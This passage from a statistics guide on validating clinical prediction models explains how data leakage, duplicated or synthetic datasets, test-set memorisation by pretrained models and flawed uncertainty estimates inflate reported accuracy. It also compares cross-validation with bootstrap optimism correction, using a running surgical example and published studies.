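The first two terms describe accuracy without overfitting to the test set. *A* is the limit that accuracy approaches with unlimited data. Since *a* and *b* are both negative, accuracy starts below *A* and rises as *n* grows. The term *z*/√*n* is the inflation from overfitting to the test set, including through repeated use. Random variation in the observed accuracy has a standard deviation that also shrinks as 1/√*n*. The team publishes only if the observed accuracy is above a threshold, which is higher for small studies.

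One of their simulated examples shows how the true and observed accuracies can move in opposite directions. It uses *A* = 0.75, *a* = −0.75, *b* = −0.57 and *z* = 0.85, which gives these averages before any selection for publication:

| Patients | True accuracy | Average observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 80% |
| 100 | 70% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 76% |

Publication bias further raises the reported accuracy of small studies, because their results vary most and those below a threshold go unpublished. Overfitting instead shifts the whole distribution of results upwards, and Saidi and colleagues use this difference to estimate the two effects separately.

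The method recovered the true learning curve well in simulations, including one where 20 teams chose predictors on all the data before splitting it. The researchers then applied it to published studies of brain disorders and compared the estimated limit *A* with the accuracy of a large later study:

| Task, using brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Large study: accuracy (participants) |
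|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 88% (84–96%) | 91% (85,721) |
| Schizophrenia or healthy | 73% (70–81%) | 80% (1,100) |
| Autism or healthy | 87% (80–93%) | 75% (1,026) |

Two of the large studies fall within the interval, but the autism study falls well below it. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism model could still be improved. Their correction may equally have removed too little of the inflation, and three comparisons are too few to tell which explanation is right.

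The assumptions also matter more with real data than in the simulations. Real editors and researchers do not apply a sharp threshold, and the team had to exclude published studies with unusually low accuracies to make the data fit one. Some errors do not shrink as the sample grows. For example, a predictor that is a disguised version of the outcome inflates accuracy as much with 10,000 patients as with 100. The estimated limits are therefore better treated as rough corrections than as a field's true accuracy.

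### Other reasons why small studies might score higher

Besides selection, differences in how small and large studies collect data could explain the pattern. Small studies often recruit at a single hospital, with one scanner and strict entry criteria, and compare patients who clearly have a disease with healthy volunteers. Large studies are more likely to combine several hospitals and include mild or ambiguous cases.

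More uniform patients can make prediction easier. Suppose a measurement differs by one standard deviation between two equally large groups, so it can classify people with 69% accuracy. If stricter recruitment reduces the spread within each group by 30% and leaves the difference between the groups unchanged, accuracy rises to 76%. Small studies may also take better measurements. Vabalas and colleagues report that one participant in their autism research can take up to four hours of an experimenter's time, which is hardly possible with thousands of people.

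Uniform patients and selection probably both contribute, and the published correlations cannot show how much each does. A model that scored 90% because its patients were unusually uniform may reach 90% again on the next patients who meet the same criteria at the same hospital, and do worse elsewhere. A model that scored 90% because the team chose the best of many results will probably do worse even at that hospital. Testing the unchanged model on the hospital's next few hundred eligible patients would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

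## Leakage: when the test patients are not new

A random split is fair only if the test patients are new to the model. Suppose the surgical team's 200 rows are 200 operations on 150 people, 50 of whom had two. If the team splits the table by row, about 40% of the test rows will belong to someone whose other operation is in the training set. Even if the team makes every choice without looking at the test scores, the accuracy it reports can be much too high.

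To prevent this, researchers have to decide on the independent unit, which is whatever will be new each time a clinic uses the model. For most clinical models this is the patient, so all of one patient's rows belong in either the training set or the test set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give the general rule that test data should relate to the training data as future clinical data will. A model that forecasts next month's symptoms for existing patients can therefore be trained on their earlier records, and the data should be split by date.

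A table with one row per patient can also leak. It may contain duplicate rows, artificial patients generated from real ones, or a column that indirectly reveals the outcome.

### Exact duplicates

Let *d* be the share of test rows that have an exact copy in the training data, and *a* the model's accuracy on new patients. A model that memorises its training data gets every copied row right, so

reported accuracy = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*

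With *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 80%, the reported accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. If two-thirds of the test rows are copies, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will also have a reported accuracy of 90%, even though it does no better than predicting "no complication" for every surgical patient.

Most models memorise only partly. If a model's accuracy on its own training rows is *t*, the formula becomes

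reported accuracy = *a* + *d*(*t* − *a*)

The difference *t* − *a* is the model's optimism, so duplicates restore a share *d* of the optimism that splitting the data should have removed. Duplicates have little effect on a logistic regression with few coefficients, but a nearest-neighbour rule benefits fully from every copy.

A heart disease file on Kaggle, a site where users share datasets, shows how large *d* can be. Only 302 of its 1,025 rows are distinct, so each distinct row appears 3.4 times on average. The rows come from the Cleveland heart disease database, which has 303 patients according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* page. In a random 80/20 split, a test row that appears three times in the file has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having a copy in the training set. A model that memorises its training data and has a true accuracy of 80% would then score about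 99%.

Duplicates can also arise when researchers merge datasets. OpenML, another site for sharing data, lists a heart disease table with 1,190 rows from five older sources, including the 303 Cleveland patients and a set of 270 called Statlog. Statlog is a subset of the Cleveland patients, so the merged table contains most Cleveland patients twice. *Heart Failure Prediction Dataset* (fedesoriano, 2021) is a cleaned version with 918 rows, 272 fewer. If the duplicates in the merged table come in pairs, about 37% of the test rows in an 80/20 split have a copy in the training set, enough to raise accuracy from 80% to 87%.

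Identical rows are easy to delete, but they do not always belong to the same person. When a table has only a few coarse predictors, two men of the same age may well share every value. A search for exact matches also misses copies with one number rounded differently. Patient identifiers solve both problems, if the table includes them.

### Several recordings of one person

Saeb and colleagues use four imaginary people to explain the effect of repeated measurements. Two are healthy and always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second respectively. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Researchers record each person ten times and try to diagnose the disease from walking speed.

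If the researchers split the data by recording, the training data include the slow healthy walker's other recordings, all at 0.4 metres per second and labelled healthy. The model classifies the remaining recording correctly just by matching it to that person's others. It does the same for everybody and scores 100%. If the researchers split the data by person, the model has to classify the slow healthy walker using only the other three people's recordings, and it gets this wrong. Its accuracy is then roughly 50%.

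A widely used public dataset contains 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have Parkinson's disease. *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* lists published accuracies on it from 91.4% to 100%, and suggests that some studies may have had the same people in both training and test data. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) measured the effect of this overlap by changing only how they split the data, keeping the type of model and the number of folds fixed. They did the same with a second dataset of 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, where the task was to predict symptom severity.

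| Task | Measure | Split by recording | Split by person | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or healthy | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.200 (0.087–0.330) |
| Severity of symptoms | R² | 0.106 | −0.065 | 0.171 (0.138–0.225) |

The voice recordings still contained some information about the disease when the researchers split them by person, but the 0.693 is imprecise because the table has only eight healthy people. The recordings no longer contained any information about severity. A negative R² means that the model did worse than predicting the same average score for every patient.

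The gap tends to shrink as the number of people grows, because individuals become harder to tell apart. Saeb and colleagues used phone sensor data from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. When they split the data by record, the error rate was about 2% however many people they included, but when they split it by person, the rate fell from 27% with two people to about 7% with all 30.

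They also reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 (45%) had split by record. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in the ones that split by person, though the two groups studied different problems. The practice is at least as common in research on brain recordings. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* reviewed 63 studies that tried to identify a clinical disorder, and found only 17 that had clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split.

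Splitting by person corrects the score but does not improve the model, which may still have learned to recognise its training patients instead of the disease. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, 2017), a reply to Saeb and colleagues, describes this as a problem that the split does not fix. Solving it requires recordings from more people, and further recordings of the same people add little.

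### Artificial patients created before the split

When few patients have the event, researchers often add artificial ones so that the model sees equal numbers of both groups. This is called oversampling. A popular method, SMOTE, takes a patient *i* with the event, picks a similar patient *j* who also had it, and places a new patient at a random point between them:

x_new = xᵢ + *u* × (xⱼ − xᵢ), with *u* drawn at random between 0 and 1

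If the team oversamples before splitting the data, a real patient can end up in the test set while artificial patients made from that patient are in the training set. Other artificial patients end up in the test set and closely resemble the training patients they were made from.

This error explains a series of nearly perfect results on preterm birth. A public database contains 300 recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, one per pregnancy, and 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. To match the 262 term cases, a team has to add 224 artificial preterm cases, so 85% of the preterm cases are artificial.

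Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, identified 11 studies that they suspected of oversampling before the split. They rebuilt each one and came close to the published results only when they made the same error. They then repeated the analyses with oversampling confined to the training data. Four of the 11 show the difference:

| Model in the original study | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
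|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Neural network | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

Across all 11 studies, the AUROC after correction was between 0.47 and 0.62. Vandewiele and colleagues also tried the faulty procedure on 10,000 artificial cases with five random predictors and randomly assigned outcomes. The AUROC was 0.95 when they oversampled before the split and 0.48 when they oversampled after it.

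A reconstruction cannot prove what the original teams did, and some papers left out details. But where details were missing, Vandewiele and colleagues chose the option most favourable to the model and still could not get near the published scores without the leak.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal the same kind of error. If a study tests each of the 38 real preterm births once, 36 correct predictions give a sensitivity of 94.7% and 37 give 97.4%, so 96% is impossible. Averaging sensitivity over the parts of a cross-validation allows more values. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), which revisits the preterm studies, therefore considers every possible way of dividing the patients among those parts.

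More recent work on the database also gave a poor result. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, Adetunji (2026) kept all data from each recording together and got an AUROC of 0.493 with 92 predictors, no better than guessing. The recordings may still help predict preterm birth, since Adetunji cites a neural network that reached 0.74 to 0.78, also with each recording's data kept together.

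Researchers can avoid the leak by splitting the data first and oversampling only the training data, separately in each round of cross-validation. Even then, oversampling distorts the predicted risks. The error also occurs outside preterm birth research. *Predicting stroke occurrence* (2025), an online project report, counts more than nine papers that made it with one open stroke dataset.

### Predictors recorded after the outcome

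A table can also leak when every test patient is new, if one of its columns depends on the outcome. Suppose the surgical table records whether each patient received antibiotics in the 30 days after the operation. Doctors gave them to 90% of the patients who developed a complication, often because of it, and to 5% of the others. A rule that predicts a complication for everybody who received antibiotics has an accuracy of

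(0.30 × 0.90) + (0.70 × 0.95) = 93.5%

On the morning of the operation, no patient has received these antibiotics yet, so the rule predicts "no complication" for everyone and its accuracy falls to 70%.

Splitting by patient does not expose this leak, because the column is just as informative in the test set. Testing the model at another hospital won't expose it either if researchers there assemble the table afterwards from the same kind of records. The team has to work out when each value became known and drop every predictor that was not available when the prediction would be made. Length of stay and discharge diagnoses are obvious candidates for removal. A laboratory test is harder to judge, because a doctor may have ordered it only after noticing the first signs of the complication.

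### Milder leaks: scaling and missing values

Many teams standardise their predictors before splitting the data, subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The test patients then contribute to the mean and standard deviation, so some information about them reaches the model. The effect is usually tiny, because the scaling is the same for every patient and doesn't use the outcomes. In logistic regression without a penalty, the coefficients cancel any rescaling, so the predictions don't change.

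Filling in missing values with the column average does similarly little harm. Some otherwise good methods estimate missing values partly from the outcome. Using one of these on the whole table, test patients included, is more serious because a test patient's outcome can then influence the values filled in for that patient's own predictors.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested a related step on blood samples from 59 people, each with 22,277 gene measurements. They kept the 50 measurements that varied most, without looking at who had Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.502 when they chose the measurements on all 59 people and 0.518 when they chose them on just the training data, so the leak gave no advantage. This is weak evidence because the model did no better than guessing either way and so gained little from its predictors. When they used the diagnoses to choose the 50 measurements, choosing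 them on all 59 people instead of just the training data raised the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.998.

It is still best to do every such step using only the training data. Modern software makes this easy, and readers then do not have to judge whether a particular leak was harmless.

### Two Kaggle datasets with no known origin

The earlier examples used data from real patients, but two Kaggle tables, one on stroke and one on diabetes, may not have. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked each table against nine items on the origin of data from the TRIPOD+AI guideline. Neither table met any of them, and there was no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. According to Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the tables contained thousands of duplicated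 observations and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real patient records.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction model studies based on these two tables. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that the studies came from 32 countries. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles. Developers had built another 11 models into tools for computers or phones, and two of these tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the article appeared.

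Some researchers gave conflicting accounts of where the stroke data came from. Two papers cited clinics in Bangladesh, one cited clinical volunteers, and another cited health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. One paper said the origin was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

Gibson and his co-author Adrian Barnett raised concerns about one of the papers on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. The paper's corresponding author replied that the field accepted the data, citing 25 other articles that had used it. The journal, *Scientific Reports*, retracted the paper in April 2026 because the researchers could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy. By mid-May it had retracted three such papers and was investigating three more. In July, QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works, reported a total of seven retractions across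 all journals.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to describe where their data come from, and that the two datasets do not violate its terms of service. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" on the platform, but said these datasets were for benchmarking and development, not medical research or decisions. When Gibson reported the misuse directly, a representative said Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, and added that it was "unclear what response you are looking for from this request".

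Kaggle's defence is reasonable if users can tell which patients are invented, because a student can learn to fit a logistic regression on invented patients. Gibson and colleagues want repositories and journals to require reports of data provenance, and have recommended that Kaggle remove both datasets.

Review articles spread the problem further because their readers see only a model's name and its accuracy. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, included ten studies that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. It does not name the Kaggle datasets. Image data are also affected. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a Kaggle collection of unverified photographs of children, meant for detecting autism, that more than 90 papers had used by December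 2025.

### Why no validation method repairs such data

If a team deletes the duplicates from the stroke table, uses nested cross-validation and reports an accuracy with a proper confidence interval, it will have a fair estimate of how well the model predicts further rows from the same source. If the rows are a hospital's records, they come from a population of patients that the clinic's future patients probably resemble. But if a computer program generated the rows, the team has estimated how well the model would predict the program's next rows, and no way of dividing or resampling the table can turn this into an estimate for patients.

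The missing documentation also prevents the team from checking for the other leaks. The team would need dates to know whether a patient's blood glucose was measured before or after the stroke, and a description of the sampling to know whether two similar rows are two people or two visits by one person.

The team can still test its finished model on real patients, and a model built on invented data could in principle pass. All the evidence for the model would then come from that test, and the accuracy measured on the Kaggle table would add nothing to it.

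### Public test data in pretrained models

A team can also have real patients, one row for each and a clean split, and still test a pretrained model on rows that were in its training data. Developers train large language models on text from the web, which includes popular data tables. They train tabular foundation models on large collections of tables so that these models can make predictions for a new table with little or no further fitting. If the new table is public, its test rows and their outcomes may already have been in that collection.

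Bordt and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word. GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine, two classic teaching datasets. Both models also did reasonably well on tables released after their training, so memorisation explains only part of their performance. In a clinical example from *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o supplied the column names of a public heart disease dataset and produced realistic rows. The column names are stronger evidence of memorisation than the rows, since a model with some medical knowledge could generate plausible patients.

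Asking a language model to recite a table is an unreliable test of whether it has seen the table, because a model can have seen data without being able to repeat it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that one model completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly and another only 5. Recitation tests found almost no evidence that the models had seen two other famous tables, although a different kind of test suggested that they had.

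Developers of tabular foundation models can check for leakage by searching the training collection directly. *FlexTab* (2026) compared its roughly 300,000 training tables with its 158 evaluation tables. Exact row matching flagged 8 of the 158 as overlapping, and a search for similar tables raised the total to 25. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) looked for overlaps before training a version of its model on real data. It compared dataset names, column structures, rows and columns, inspected the descriptions by hand, and excluded any table that matched.

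Overlap does not always raise the score much. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) compared two tabular foundation models on tables from their own training collections and on similar tables from outside them, and found no detectable advantage on the familiar tables. However, the comparison would have missed any effect smaller than about one place in the ranking of models.

The surest protection is to test on records that have never been public, or that appeared only after the model's training ended. The surgical team's 200 patients would qualify, as long as nobody at the hospital has posted the table online.

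## Cross-validation and the bootstrap: getting more from the same patients

Resampling lets the surgical team use all 200 patients to both build and test its model. The team fits the final model to the full table, then repeats the whole analysis on different parts of the table to estimate how well such a model performs on new patients.

Many developers don't use these methods. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed scores that hospitals use hundreds of millions of times a year. Only 4 of the 19 studies with any internal validation used cross-validation or the bootstrap.

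### Three forms of cross-validation

The basic version, *k*-fold cross-validation, has these steps:

1. Divide the patients at random into *k* equal parts, or folds, with the same share of events in each. Keep all rows from one patient in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside and build a model on the others.
3. Use that model to predict the outcomes in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has been set aside once.
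5. Calculate the performance measure in each fold and average the results, or calculate it once from all the predictions together.
6. Build the final model on all the patients with the same procedure.

Like the score from a single split, the cross-validated score slightly underestimates the performance of a final model fitted to all the patients. In the earlier linear regression example, with 20 coefficients and 200 patients, five folds raise the expected error by 3%, the same as an 80/20 split, while ten folds raise it by about 1% and two folds by about 13%. Five or ten folds are therefore usually enough.

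Leave-one-out cross-validation, which makes every patient a separate fold, removes nearly all of this pessimism but can badly distort the AUROC. Suppose the surgical predictors are useless and the model predicts the complication rate among its training patients. When the team leaves out a patient with a complication, 59 of the other 199 had one, so the prediction is 29.6%. When it leaves out a patient without a complication, the prediction is 60/199, or 30.2%. Every patient with a complication then ranks below every patient without one, and the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Leaving out one patient with a complication and one without each time avoids the problem, but requires fitting 60 × 140 = 8,400 models in the surgical data.

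Results from a single run of *k*-fold cross-validation also depend on how the patients happened to fall into folds. Repeated cross-validation reduces this dependence:

1. Run *k*-fold cross-validation and record the result.
2. Shuffle the patients into new folds and run it again.
3. Continue for 20 or more runs and average the results.

Nested cross-validation is for teams that tune their model or choose between several. It has an inner loop for making choices and an outer loop for testing them:

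1. Divide the patients into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining patients into inner folds.
3. Run cross-validation on the inner folds for each candidate setting, and choose the setting with the best score.
4. Build a model with that setting on all the patients outside the outer test fold.
5. Score this model once on the outer test fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every outer fold and average the scores.
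7. To get the final model, run steps 2 to 4 on the full dataset.

The outer rounds may choose different settings, which is acceptable because the average score evaluates the whole procedure, including the choice of setting.

### Repeating every step that uses the data

These methods work only if the team starts each round from the raw data and repeats every step that the data influenced, such as filling in missing values, choosing predictors, deciding whether a relationship is curved, tuning the model, and setting the threshold for a positive prediction. Otherwise the test patients have already influenced the model.

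*Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a bootstrap analysis that follows this rule. The researchers repeated the candidate screening, predictor selection and model fitting in each of 1,000 rounds. They also recorded how often each predictor was selected, which shows how much the final list depends on chance.

Leaving a model-building step out of the bootstrap makes the estimated optimism too small. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* used the same tuned settings in all 200 bootstrap rounds. The paper describes its estimate as a lower bound because it misses the optimism from tuning.

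### Bootstrap optimism correction

Riley and Collins used the bootstrap to measure how unstable predictions are, and it can also estimate optimism. The method uses the original dataset as a stand-in for the population. The team can then measure how much a model's score falls between the sample used to build it and the "population" that the sample came from. The usual version, which Harrell popularised, has these steps:

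1. Build the model on all *n* patients and calculate its apparent AUROC.
2. Draw *n* patients from the dataset with replacement.
3. Repeat every modelling step on this bootstrap sample.
4. Calculate the new model's AUROC on its own bootstrap sample and on the original dataset.
5. Subtract the AUROC on the original dataset from the AUROC on the bootstrap sample.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 200 times and average the differences. This average is the estimated optimism.
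7. Subtract it from the apparent AUROC in step 1.

Suppose the surgical model has an apparent AUROC of 0.85. The bootstrap models average 0.88 on their own samples and 0.80 on the original 200 patients. Then

estimated optimism = 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08

corrected AUROC = 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77

The bootstrap models score higher on their own samples than the original model did on the full data, because each sample contains only about 127 different patients, some of them repeated, and is easier to overfit. The team should report 0.77 for the model it built on all 200 patients. The correction changes only the reported score, so the model's predicted risks are still too extreme unless the team also shrinks the coefficients.

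In *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 2,188 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I. Going from 8 predictors to 17 raised the apparent AUROC from 0.819 to 0.832 but the corrected AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.811, so nearly all of the apparent gain was optimism.

### The average model and the delivered model

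Cross-validation never tests the model that doctors will use. Bates and colleagues concluded that its result estimates the average performance of the models that the procedure would produce from many datasets drawn from the same population.

Suppose two hospitals have patients with identical predictor values but outcomes that differ by chance, and each hospital fits and cross-validates a model. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the second hospital's cross-validation result is exactly as informative about the first hospital's model as the first hospital's own result. This is because the cross-validation result depends only on the residuals, while the model's true error depends only on how far its coefficients are from the correct ones, and in this type of regression the residuals and coefficients are independent. Bates and colleagues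 also show that the same limitation applies to the bootstrap, and to a random split if the team refits the model to all the data afterwards.

Using the cross-validation estimate for one particular model instead of the average model usually makes little practical difference. With 100 patients and 20 coefficients, the true errors of the fitted models vary around 1.25σ² with a standard deviation of about 0.09σ², while the cross-validation estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.2σ². Applying the estimate to one model therefore increases the estimate's typical error by only about a tenth. Bates and colleagues also simulated logistic regression and found a weak correlation between the cross-validation result and the fitted model's true error, so in that case the result contains a little information about the specific model.

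Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, try to estimate the performance of one specific model. The team delivers the model from a single split and takes a weighted average of that model's own test score and the average score over many other splits:

estimate = (own score/*s*² + average score/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the model's own test score, and *t* is the standard deviation of true performance among models from different splits. Suppose the surgical model gets 90% on its 40 test patients, the average over other splits is 84%, *s* is 5 percentage points and *t* is 2. The model's own score then has a weight of 14%, and the estimate is 84.8%. This weight would be larger if the models' true performance varied more.

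Pan and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 150 cases and on 300 records of hourly bicycle rentals, using another 17,079 records to determine the true value. The combined estimate was about as accurate as the better of the two estimates it combines, and sometimes slightly more accurate. When they trained on 80 rental records and tested on 220, its average error was about 6% smaller than that of either estimate alone. The 95% intervals contained the true value between 85% and 96% of the time, depending on the setting. However, the delivered model has learned from only part of the data. The surgical team would probably benefit more from a better model built on all 200 patients than from a slightly more specific estimate.

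### Why the spread across folds is not a standard error

Papers often report a cross-validated score with a plus-or-minus figure calculated from the folds. Suppose the surgical model gets 34, 38, 35, 37 and 36 patients right in five folds of 40. Its mean accuracy is 90%, and the five accuracies have a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points. This standard deviation measures how much scores vary between test sets of 40, not the uncertainty of the mean.

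Dividing by √5 gives 1.8 points, but this would be the standard error only if the five results were independent. Any two models share 120 of their 160 training patients. Each patient is also used to test one model and train the other four, so an unusual patient can affect all five results.

Repeated cross-validation makes the mistake worse. Twenty runs of ten-fold cross-validation produce 200 scores, and dividing their standard deviation by √200 gives a very small number. By adding more runs, a team could make this "standard error" as small as it liked without recruiting any new patients.

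Another common method treats the *n* individual prediction errors as independent. Bates and colleagues write the true variance of their average as

variance = [ *a*₁ + (*n*/*k* − 1)*a*₂ + (*n* − *n*/*k*)*a*₃ ] / *n*

where *a*₁ is the variance of one patient's error, *a*₂ is the covariance between two patients in the same fold, and *a*₃ is the covariance between two patients in different folds. The common method keeps only *a*₁, although the covariances are typically positive. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, it made the variance 2.65 times too small. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

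The problem is milder in ordinary clinical tables. With 100 cases, 20 predictors and a fairly weak signal, the intervals missed 18% of the time instead of 10%. A team still can't simply estimate the missing covariances. Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that one run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of the variance.

Bates and colleagues hold out one fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare its result with the score on the held-out fold. The average squared difference, minus the part due to chance in the held-out fold, estimates how far cross-validation tends to be from the truth. They repeated this over 200 random divisions of the data. In the example with 20 predictors, the new intervals missed the true value 8% of the time and were on average 1.23 times as wide as the standard ones. Confusingly, they call this method nested cross-validation,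 the same name used for the method whose inner loop chooses settings, although here the inner loop measures uncertainty.

Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, show that two established bootstrap intervals describe uncertainty about the average model rather than the delivered model. The difference matters little for the AUROC when there are many events per predictor, but it matters a lot for the calibration slope, whose ideal value is 1. In the GUSTO-I data with 17 predictors, one established method gave an interval for the slope of 0.877 to 0.924. An interval designed for the delivered model ran from 0.755 to 1.053, which includes 1, so the data were compatible with no overfitting.

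That interval required a second bootstrap inside every round, with 100 samples in each of 1,000 rounds. Takano and colleagues also give a faster approximation that uses only numbers from the ordinary bootstrap. The team subtracts each round's optimism from the original apparent AUROC. If one surgical bootstrap model scores 0.90 on its own sample and 0.79 on the original data, its optimism is 0.11 and the result is 0.85 − 0.11 = 0.74. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. This interval is too narrow when there are very few events per predictor, so it would somewhat understate the uncertainty in the surgical study.

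### How much repetition helps

For repeated random splits, the variance of the average over *K* splits is

variance = σ²/*K* + τ(*K* − 1)/*K*

where σ² is the variance of the score from a single split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. More splits shrink the first term towards zero. The second term approaches τ, which remains because all the splits use the same patients.

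Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much repeated splitting reduces evaluation noise. They drew many small study datasets from much larger ones, repeatedly split each into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and used a large separate set to find each model's true performance. They then calculated how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of the repeated splits.

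In simulations with 1,000 training cases, using 200 splits was equivalent to having a test set about 5 times as large for ridge regression, 10 times as large for a small neural network and 15 times as large for a method that draws random features at every fit. On images of lymph node tissue and on written reviews, using 20 splits was equivalent to having up to about 11 times as much test data.

A factor of 5 means the result is about as precise as if the team could test on everybody, because each test set held a fifth of the data. For the surgical team, it would reduce the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% from about 9 percentage points to about 4. Factors above 5 are possible because averaging over many models also cancels errors peculiar to individual models. They do not mean that the data contain more patients, and they apply to the average model. None of the experiments used a clinical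 table, but the advice to "split repeatedly" is also sound for small medical datasets, where refitting a regression takes a fraction of a second.

### Bootstrap or cross-validation for a regression model

In *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) compared the methods on real patient data. They divided two large datasets into many small ones, each with about five events per predictor, and fitted a logistic regression to each. They then checked each corrected AUROC against the model's performance on the patients in all the other small datasets.

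| | Down syndrome screening | Emergency caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Small datasets | 50 | 150 |
| Patients with the event in each | 15 or 16 | 25 or 26 |
| Patients without it in each | 66 or 67 | 102 or 103 |
| Predictors | 3 | 5 |
| Mean apparent AUROC | 0.915 | 0.741 |
| Mean AUROC on the other patients | 0.886 | 0.681 |

Leave-one-out cross-validation underestimated the AUROC for both outcomes, and a single split underestimated it for caesareans. One run of ten-fold cross-validation was right on average, but its estimates varied a lot. The bootstrap, ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times, and cross-validation that left out one patient from each group at a time were all unbiased and about equally accurate.

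Smith and colleagues also ran the same analysis 50 times on one caesarean dataset, changing only the random numbers. Single runs of ten-fold cross-validation gave AUROCs from 0.594 to 0.773, partly because each fold contained only two or three women with the event. The range narrowed to 0.669 to 0.707 with 20 repeats, and was 0.686 to 0.700 with 200 bootstrap samples. A team that runs ten-fold cross-validation once on so few events could therefore find the model poor or fairly good by chance. The narrow bootstrap range shows only that the calculation is repeatable, since all 50 analyses used the same women.

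The methods start to give different results when data are scarcer. In Smith and colleagues' simulations with five or fewer events per predictor, the bootstrap tended to overestimate the AUROC, and cross-validation underestimated it by a smaller amount. But the bootstrap estimates varied less from dataset to dataset. With two events per predictor, their mean squared error, which counts both bias and variation, was generally lower than that of cross-validation.

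Iba and colleagues found that the bias remaining in a corrected AUROC depends on the number of patients as well as the number of events. They simulated models with 8 predictors and 24 events, or three events per predictor. When half the patients had the event, a dataset contained 48 people, and the corrected AUROC was still 0.03 to 0.04 too high. When 6.25% had the event, a dataset contained 384 people, and the remaining bias was at most 0.01.

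Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, give a mathematical explanation. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original patients, so a model fitted to it has more predictors per distinct patient than the original model had. This hardly matters when there are few predictors and many patients. When the number of predictors is a sizeable fraction of the number of patients, the bootstrap models overfit to a different degree from the original. Their optimism is then no longer a good estimate of the original model's, and drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't fix this.

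Park and Lee proved this for logistic regression with normally distributed predictors. When the predictors are useless and half the patients have the event, about 29% of the optimism in the AUROC remains after correction. With 20 useless predictors and 200 patients, their formula gives an apparent AUROC of about 0.68 and a corrected one of about 0.55, although the true value is 0.50. They also calculated the bias for 48 combinations of event rate, signal strength and number of predictors (2 to 20 per 100 patients). In 10 of them, the predictors perfectly separated patients with and without the event in the bootstrap samples, so the models had no finite solution. In the other 38, the corrected AUROC was too high, by up to 0.101.

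For a regression with at least ten events per predictor, either the bootstrap or repeated cross-validation is adequate. The surgical study has only three events per predictor, so its bootstrap-corrected AUROC of 0.77 is probably still somewhat optimistic. The team would do better to report repeated cross-validation as well. If that gave 0.74, the true value could plausibly lie between the two, and readers would see that the choice of method matters at this sample size.

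### The bootstrap under-corrects very flexible models

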